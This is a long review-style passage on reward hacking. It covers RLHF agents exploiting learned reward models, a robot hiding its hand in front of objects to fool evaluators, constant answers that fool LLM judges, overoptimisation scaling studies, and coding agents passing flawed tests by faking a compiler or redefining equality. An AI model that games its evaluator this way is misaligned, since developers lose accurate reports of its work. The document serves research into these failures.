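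The linear explanation is only partly right for deep networks, which are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, although they would usually lie on the same one if the linear explanation were correct. The network was also markedly less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. The factor of 388 therefore applies to linear scores and cannot be assumed for a deep network.

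The one-step attack also fails fairly often. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites classifier error rates of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for step sizes that varied by a factor of 16. In a linear model, a step 16 times as large would move the score 16 times as far. Here the largest steps did little more than the smallest, presumably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens further away. An optimiser can instead take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, which takes more computation but no more insight.

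Text poses another difficulty because a search cannot adjust a word by a small amount. Even when a gradient search finds high-scoring text, as Kwa and colleagues' search did, a language model may almost never write that text.

### Small learners and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning usually uses less information than these attacks, because it learns from the reward model's scores and not from its gradient. Even so, small learners exploited the reward in some of the earliest deep-learning experiments with learned rewards. The table gives the set-up of four cases from work by OpenAI and DeepMind.

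| Task | Optimiser | Evaluator | Comparisons used to train the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 2017 | A2C, for 50 million steps | Three small networks, averaged | About 5,000, all from early play |
| Grasping, 2017 | Reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on the choices of a person watching video | Not reported |
| Three Atari games, 2018 | DQfD, for 50 million steps | One small network, frozen | 6,800 |
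| Summaries, 2020 | PPO, training a language model of up to 6.7 billion parameters | Language model of the same size | Up to 64,832 |

A2C and DQfD are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and DQfD also learns from recordings of expert play. None of the four optimisers calculated gradients through the evaluator. In the summaries case, however, PPO used a helper network to predict scores during training, and that network started from the reward model's weights.

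Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but they also tested collecting them all at the start. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so volleys repeated endlessly. With comparisons collected throughout training, 3,300 were enough for an agent to play about as well as one trained on the real score.

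In the Pong experiment, a program compared clips using the game's real score, so labelling mistakes cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the change in the agent's behaviour during training, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong presumably loses far more points than it wins, so early clips contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for. The agent became competent at the part of the game that the reward model had learned, and did not have to find an obscure flaw.

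OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to pick up objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that evaluators mistakenly thought it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post gives no training figures for this task, but a backflip task from the same project took about 900 human comparisons and 70 hours of simulated experience.

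The robot did not need a model of the evaluator to learn this policy, although the post describes such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators". Putting a hand roughly in front of an object is easier than grasping it, and the two looked alike on camera. If an early attempt looked like a grasp and the person preferred it, training would make similar attempts more frequent. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error.

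Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models that had seen much better play. They first trained agents and reward models together on nine Atari games, adding new comparisons as the agents' behaviour changed. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the frozen model's predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

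The method could work in these games, since agents trained alongside their reward models had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues link the failure to the timing of the learned rewards, which matched the real score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If a reward model rewards an action slightly before the agent completes it, for example, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly without ever completing the action.

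The optimiser was not especially robust either. The researchers found by accident that blanking out the on-screen score slightly differently in the expert recordings and in the agent's own play reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on those recordings. The optimiser still found the reward model's errors, because every step of training pushed it towards a higher predicted reward.

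*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the same reversal with language. Optimisation helped at first, and people preferred summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. When the researchers kept optimising against a fixed reward model, its scores continued to rise but the summaries got worse. Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation, since labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

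The reward models in the game experiments were also weak. Their networks had well under a million parameters and learned from a few thousand comparisons. These cases show that exploitation does not require a capable optimiser, but leave open whether a weak one could have exploited a much better reward model.

### Who does the searching

The researchers in these experiments wanted agents that played well or wrote good summaries, and the training algorithm found the reward model's errors without anyone looking for them. In other demonstrations of weak systems beating an evaluator, the people running the demonstration contributed much more to the result.

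*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same answer to every question. Although the answer was unrelated to the questions, language-model judges rated the null model among the best systems. It had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The developers of such benchmarks had already added corrections for length and style to make them harder to game.

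The program in this experiment repeats one text and has no optimisation capability. Skilled researchers with a clear aim found that text, so the experiment does not show a weak system exploiting a learned objective. It supports the error premise, because judges that are used to rank serious systems gave very high scores to a worthless answer. It supports the reach premise only for optimisers about as capable as those researchers.

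It does show, however, that using an exploit can take far less ability than finding it. Once someone has found a text that wins, any system can repeat it. A weak policy could also pick up such a text from its training data, and reinforcement learning would then make it more common if the evaluator rewarded it. A risk estimate based only on the policy's own search ability would leave this out.

The fast gradient sign method falls somewhere between the null model and the game-playing agents. People derived the rule and must provide the gradient, but a short calculation then finds the flaw in a particular classifier and produces an image that exploits it. Sometimes the gradient can even come from a different classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a network that they had trained to resist the attack, and an ordinary network misread 40.9% of them.

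The null model's results apply to judges from 2024, and a newer judge may well reject that particular answer. More recent evidence suggests that the general weakness persists. In 2026, Wahi reported a prompt edit that more than tripled a judge's pass rate and did not require a more capable model.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. They argue that the broad knowledge of today's large models has not removed the old failures and can make them worse. The collection is good evidence that evaluators still fail in these ways, but because the cases were selected for being striking, they cannot show how often evaluators fail or whether the rate has changed.

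### What takes the place of capability

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, considers what happens when one AI system helps to train another. It notes that in practice the adversary "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks). SGD has no knowledge of the evaluator and no plan, so its success in exploiting the evaluator must have another explanation.

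Weak systems exploit learned objectives largely by making many attempts. Each agent in the 2018 Atari experiments played for 50 million steps, about 39 days of continuous play. Labelling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the speed Ibarz and colleagues assume. Those comparisons could cover less than 1% of what an agent did, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. A human player looking for flaws in the reward model would be much more efficient per attempt, but would not play for as long.

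An optimiser needs fewer attempts when it can build on partial success. Suppose an exploit consists of ten actions, and a policy takes each one with a probability of one in ten. Independent sampling produces all ten together about once in ten billion attempts. If each action raises the score by itself and the optimiser keeps every improvement, it needs about ten attempts per action, or about 100 in total. This shortcut disappears if the score rises only when all ten actions are present. An agent that can work out the whole sequence in advance then has a large advantage, so capability should matter most for exploits that give no reward until they are complete.

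A search can build on partial success without using gradients. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a tiny controller to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's simulation of it. Their search algorithm, CMA-ES, tries random variations of the controller's parameters and moves towards those that score best. It found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, even after a fireball had begun to form. This does not work in the real game. The error was in a learned simulator rather than a learned score, but the search was equally unable to distinguish exploiting the error from playing well. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which gave the search unusually good access.

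The third substitute for capability is a fixed evaluator. A slow optimiser can learn to exploit a fixed error gradually, because its earlier progress remains useful. When Ibarz and colleagues kept adding comparisons during training, people or the labelling program could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's behaviour. The predicted reward still sometimes rose while the real score fell, but only temporarily. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

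How well updating a reward model works depends on how quickly it is done. In the Atari experiments with human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a system could exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to fool the people as well. The second problem had already appeared in 2018, when human labellers of Pong and Breakout favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent therefore sometimes got more reward by deliberately dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. New labels from the same people would not have corrected this, because the reward model was predicting their choices accurately.

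Updating a learned objective also tends to leave some errors in place. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples still misread 17.9% of new ones, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. An optimiser that needs only one overrated output can use an error that the developers have not fixed.

### When crude exploits are easy to see

Cases like these are often harmless, because a weak system's tricks are crude and people notice them. Anyone who watches the Pong agent for a minute can see that something is wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the invented facts in its own field as "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", and says that the mistakes of more powerful systems are likely to be subtler and more dangerous. If that is right, developers can learn from weak systems' mistakes while they do little harm, and repair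 their evaluators before more powerful systems arrive.

People can miss a weak system's exploit if they look only at its scores and not at its outputs. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Jakob Foerster of early experiments with teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought that training was working. When they watched the agents play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The reward in these experiments was written into the program, but the behaviour would have been just as hard to spot from a learned reward.

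People use learned objectives largely so that they don't have to check outputs themselves. A person who read the null model's answer to two different questions would see that it was worthless, but an automatic benchmark exists so that nobody has to read the answers. The paper also points out that someone could use a language model to write less obvious cheating answers.

People who check a system's outputs can still miss rare exploits. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit, someone who reads 100 outputs has only a 1% chance of seeing one, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even when people notice an exploit, they may be unable to undo the damage, for example if an agent has deleted files that can't be recovered. The game experiments avoided this problem because nothing in them had any effect outside the game.

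A weak system's exploits can also be subtle. The change that fooled GoogLeNet was too small to see, and it came from a single calculation. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that a larger change is more likely to fool a classifier but easier for a person to detect. This trade-off limits an attacker who needs to succeed with a particular image, but it offers less protection when the attacker can try thousands of images and use whichever one works.

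CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, shows how an exploit can become subtle without any attempt to hide it. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A simple map does not contain enough information for this, so the network stored the missing details in a faint, high-frequency pattern that left the map looking normal to a person. In one example, a white roof with black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

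CycleGAN's training rewarded accurate reconstruction, while a second network penalised maps that did not look real. A conspicuous pattern would have increased the penalty by more than the gain from better reconstruction, so training favoured a faint one, even though CycleGAN had no concept of a human observer. Developers can accidentally create the same pressure if they correct a reward model whenever they notice an exploit and then continue training. This removes the visible exploits, and even a weak optimiser will drift towards ones that people cannot see.

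## Does a larger policy exploit a fixed objective more?

A weak system can exploit a learned objective, and a stronger one might exploit the same objective more. To test this, researchers have to keep the evaluator fixed, change only the policy and measure the true objective during optimisation. This is expensive because they normally have to pay people to judge thousands of outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using another reward model in place of people.

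### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons and treated its score as the true objective. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. They recorded both scores during optimisation, but the optimiser received only the proxy score.

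One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 described the swirling winds of a tornado, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold score went from 0.48 to −0.34 to 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, so it makes mistakes too. Scores on single questions are also erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

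### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original policy. With the original policy's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score best:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty. A larger α means a bigger gain from optimisation, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

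Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has a height of β exp(α/β − 1).

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If best-of-n peaked at 6 nats, for example, it would take about 1,100 samples to reach the peak and about 70 billion to lose the whole gain. Few developers will draw that many samples, but a training run can easily continue for too long.

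Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Both formulas summarise data and are not derived from a theory.

Optimising an imperfect proxy can also produce patterns other than a rise and then a fall in true reward. Wahi lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In some experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the true reward fell as soon as best-of-n selection began.

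### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Because the peak depends on exp(α/β), a modest fall in β can move it a long way. If α/β starts at 2, halving β puts the peak 7.4 times as far out and makes it 3.7 times as high. In best-of-n, where α also changed with proxy size, halving β alone would only double the peak's distance and height.

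*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found a result in the same direction for training in which developers repeatedly update the reward model. Gold scores were consistently better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with ones of 70 million.

Training the proxy on more data helped too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also found that reward hacking was more apparent when the proxy had less data, and more pronounced when its labels were noisy.

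Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound. Doubling the data raises this useful limit on K by at most 0.69 nats.

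To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. As predicted, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Returns diminish quickly under this formula. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 adds about 1.02 to √(log M), and another 500-fold increase would add only 0.79. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

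Aouad and colleagues sampled every answer from the same 4-billion-parameter policy, so their experiment fills a gap in the research on evaluators but cannot show what a larger policy would do.

### Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. In best-of-n, both policies' answers therefore started to get worse at about the same number of samples.

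The researchers had instead expected that the larger policy might peak much sooner, as policies did when the reward model was smaller, or learn more from each training step. In fact, the larger policy had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

One proposed explanation treats optimisation as Bayesian inference, with the original policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is found by multiplying the original probability of each output by a factor, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The factor depends on the output's score and the strength of the penalty, but not on the policy's size. Size therefore matters only through the probabilities the policy gave to outputs before optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy that writes better answers than a smaller one, but is equally likely to write answers that score too highly,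 need not overoptimise any sooner.

The result is evidence against the view that a larger policy always exploits a reward model more, but the test was narrow. It compared two policies from the GPT-3 family, one only five times the size of the other. Gao and colleagues call the test brief and recommend a closer look in case other trends appear. The gold standard was also a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment would have counted any mistake they shared as real quality.

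Gao and colleagues also did not think the policies were powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

### Larger agents and hand-written rewards

Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported an apparently opposite result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They wrote each proxy by hand with a deliberate flaw, so the proxies were not learned objectives and their errors did not come from limited training data.

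| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
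| COVID-19 policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions. At some network size, the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops.

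In the best-known case, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the cars already on the motorway a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped cars never completed their commutes.

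In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks did better on both. They manoeuvred better and survived longer, and although they shot less often, they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high reward for doing nothing.

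Whether some of the other cases count as exploitation depends on the true objective the researchers chose. In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent with the larger network imposed social distancing earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the true objective included the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though many patients would prefer the larger network's plan.

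They also varied capability in ways other than network size. In Riverraid, with a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks did not cause such a fall with this kind of proxy. Giving traffic agents finer control over acceleration, or giving COVID-19 agents more test results, lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. The true reward fell because the agents settled on different behaviour that scored no higher on the proxy, so these two results are weak evidence about optimisation capability.

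Phase transitions would be a serious problem for developers who test small systems to predict how larger ones will behave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they report results for scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues compare policies that have moved the same distance from where they started, whereas Pan and colleagues compare agents after training, however far each has moved. Two policies can follow the same curve and still finish at different points on it. Suppose both follow the reinforcement-learning curve and one reaches the peak just as training ends. If the other moves twice as far in the same number of steps, it ends with only 61% of the peak gain. A chart against training steps would show that the faster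 policy overoptimised more, but a chart against KL divergence would show no difference.

However, speed alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved more slowly. The two studies also differ in how the more capable system improves on the weaker one. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters can write any text that one with 6 billion can, though perhaps with a very different probability. The extra parameters mainly improve its typical answer. Pan and colleagues' agents began as random networks, some of them tiny. The trusted agent for the motorway task had a single layer of four units. A network that small may be unable to represent some strategies, so a larger one can make new exploits possible. This fits Pan and colleagues' definition of optimisation power as the effective search space of policies available to an agent.

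Whether a larger policy exploits an objective more also depends on how much skill the exploit needs. A sentence about a tornado is no harder to write than one about a sponge, so a better writer has no advantage in producing it. Keeping infections low by acting early requires an agent to respond to weak signs in noisy test results, which a small network may do badly. The motorway case fits this account less well, because holding a car still takes almost no skill. The difficulty may have been discovering that stopping increases the reward, since an agent that can already merge has to give up a working strategy to try it.

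Finally, the studies covered very different ranges of policy size. If exploitation increases suddenly at some size, a study that varies size by a factor of 10,000 is more likely to catch it than a comparison of two policies a factor of five apart. The flaws in the hand-written objectives were also large and permanent. Pan and colleagues found that only the motorway proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. Most learned objectives are much more accurate than that proxy on ordinary outputs, and go wrong mainly on unusual ones.

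The results are therefore compatible. Capability should matter little when every policy can already produce the exploit, and a lot when only stronger policies can discover it or carry it out. Greater capability can also improve performance on the true objective, as in Riverraid, when a more skilful way of earning the proxy reward serves that objective.

### When the policy is its own reward model

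Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A constraint keeps the policy close to the original. The trained policy contains an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training made more likely.

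*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of constraint on how far a policy could move from the original model. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the original. With loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

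Larger policies did better here. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further under the same constraint and overoptimised almost immediately. The largest policy was less prone to overoptimisation, and showed little or none with IPO, one of the methods. Summary length may partly explain the difference. The implicit reward of weaker models followed length much more closely, which suggests that a model with little capacity relies on simple features.

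In these methods, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so making it larger improves both the optimiser and the evaluator. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, so its finding does not contradict Pan and colleagues' result or confirm that larger policies are safer against a fixed evaluator.

Overoptimisation also arises, in a different way, when training does not optimise the policy against a fixed score. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the data contain one comparison that favours A over B, one that favours B over A, and none that involve C. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B does as well as one that always answers C. Training can therefore make an answer common even though nobody has judged it.

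Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results surprisingly well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. But a curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better supported across methods than any particular formula for it. Wang and colleagues also stress that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among samples. This is evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show whether larger policies make it worse.

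### Newer experiments with learned judges

Few recent experiments isolate policy size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, includes policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but it matches the proxy's size to the policy's and uses a different gold model for the larger policies. A difference in results between sizes could therefore be due to the size of the policy, the size of the proxy or the change of gold model.

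Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a fixed language-model judge with 4 billion parameters chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings. It had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen.

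Raychev and colleagues compared "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning before choosing, with "Answer-Only" judges, which choose immediately. The Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories.

With the Thinking judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest policies still had gold ratings near their highest when the recorded training ended, after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. With the Answer-Only judge, gold ratings rose with policy size and did not show this early decline. The largest policy peaked at step 450, with a rating about 300 Elo points above its best with the Thinking judge. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 85% of direct comparisons.

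This revises the conclusion from Gao and colleagues. Policy size can affect how much a fixed learned evaluator is exploited, but whether it does depends on the evaluator, and accuracy on a fixed test set does not show which evaluators are vulnerable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. A result about policy size with one reward model therefore may not hold with another.

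Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not establish why the decline came earlier. They plot the peaks against training steps, so the 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further from its starting point by step 130. If so, their result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding at equal KL divergence. The largest policy also reached the highest peak of the four sizes with the Thinking judge, so a developer who knew when to stop training would still have chosen it.

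The gold ratings are another weakness. The gold judge is an Answer-Only model from the same family as the other judges, and it labelled the data they were trained on, so it and the Answer-Only judges may share preferences that people do not have. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from 4-billion-parameter policies and chose the Answer-Only policy's story 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting where Answer-Only training earned the higher gold rating, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. Many readers would call that a failure in creative writing, so the policy may have been exploiting an error that the gold judge shared with the judge that trained it.

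## Capability and reward hacking in current language models

Most current measurements of reward hacking come from coding agents evaluated with test suites. Programmers write test suites by hand, so they are not learned objectives. Their errors arise when programmers forget cases or leave files unprotected, whereas a reward model's errors come from limited data and noisy labels. Results from test suites therefore cannot show how many errors a reward model has, or whether more training data would remove them.

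Evidence on the reach premise carries over better, because it concerns what a model does with an error that already exists. But capability probably matters more for cheating on tests than for exploiting a reward model. Cheating on a test often takes several correct steps, such as finding the test file and editing it without breaking anything else, while a single padded paragraph can be enough to get too high a score from a reward model.

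### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents write 30 complete programs. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run while it worked. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is

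Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, whichever model they used. Their pass rates on the hidden tests varied much more, and models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden pass rates. The gap grew with program size. It never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

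More search did not remove the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that looked up answers in a 2,900-line table, which Codex had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure, AIDE, chose the fake because it compared candidates by their visible scores.

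The lookup table was a deliberate exploit, but Zhao and colleagues found that such exploits were rare. Most gaps between visible and hidden test results came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, or that failed in unusual cases. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not handle columns added by a join. Most people would call this poor engineering, and Zhao and colleagues agree that it was not deliberate reward hacking.

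The formula does not reliably distinguish cheating from incompetence. When every agent passes almost all the visible tests, Δ is roughly the share of hidden tests that the agent fails. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps then means little more than that stronger models pass more difficult tests. Some compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero, so a gap of zero does not prove honesty either.

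A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows the same problem. Its developers used a different test suite, so it could not have been written to game SpecBench's visible tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, an error the developers' suite never checked for.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set narrowed some of the gaps. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work when the tests required it. But the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed, probably because the work was too hard for the agents.

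Δ measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program. Reward hacking does not require intent, so a developer who relies on visible tests has good reason to care about Δ whatever its cause. However, Δ does not show whether stronger models are less inclined to cheat. All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three helped create AIDE. They were therefore partly testing their own product, and the results were unfavourable to it.

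### A size threshold for exploiting tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what models learn about an evaluator before they start to exploit it. They trained models on 3,200 programming problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from a deliberately flawed test suite. A program could pass by redefining equality so that any answer counted as correct, stopping the test program early, or tampering with a configuration file. A complete test suite, not used in training, defined the true objective.

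The hack rate is the share of a model's solutions that score at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones. The researchers measured a model's knowledge of the evaluator by showing the model a fixed set of such solutions and asking whether each one was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without doing the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The evaluator-knowledge score is the share of solutions for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

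| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Evaluator knowledge after training | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the evaluator-knowledge score passed 0.35 at about step 124 of training, before the hack rate reached 0.25 at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues also found that removing the internal activity patterns associated with this knowledge lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy. However, ordinary failures increased, so the model did not simply become honest.

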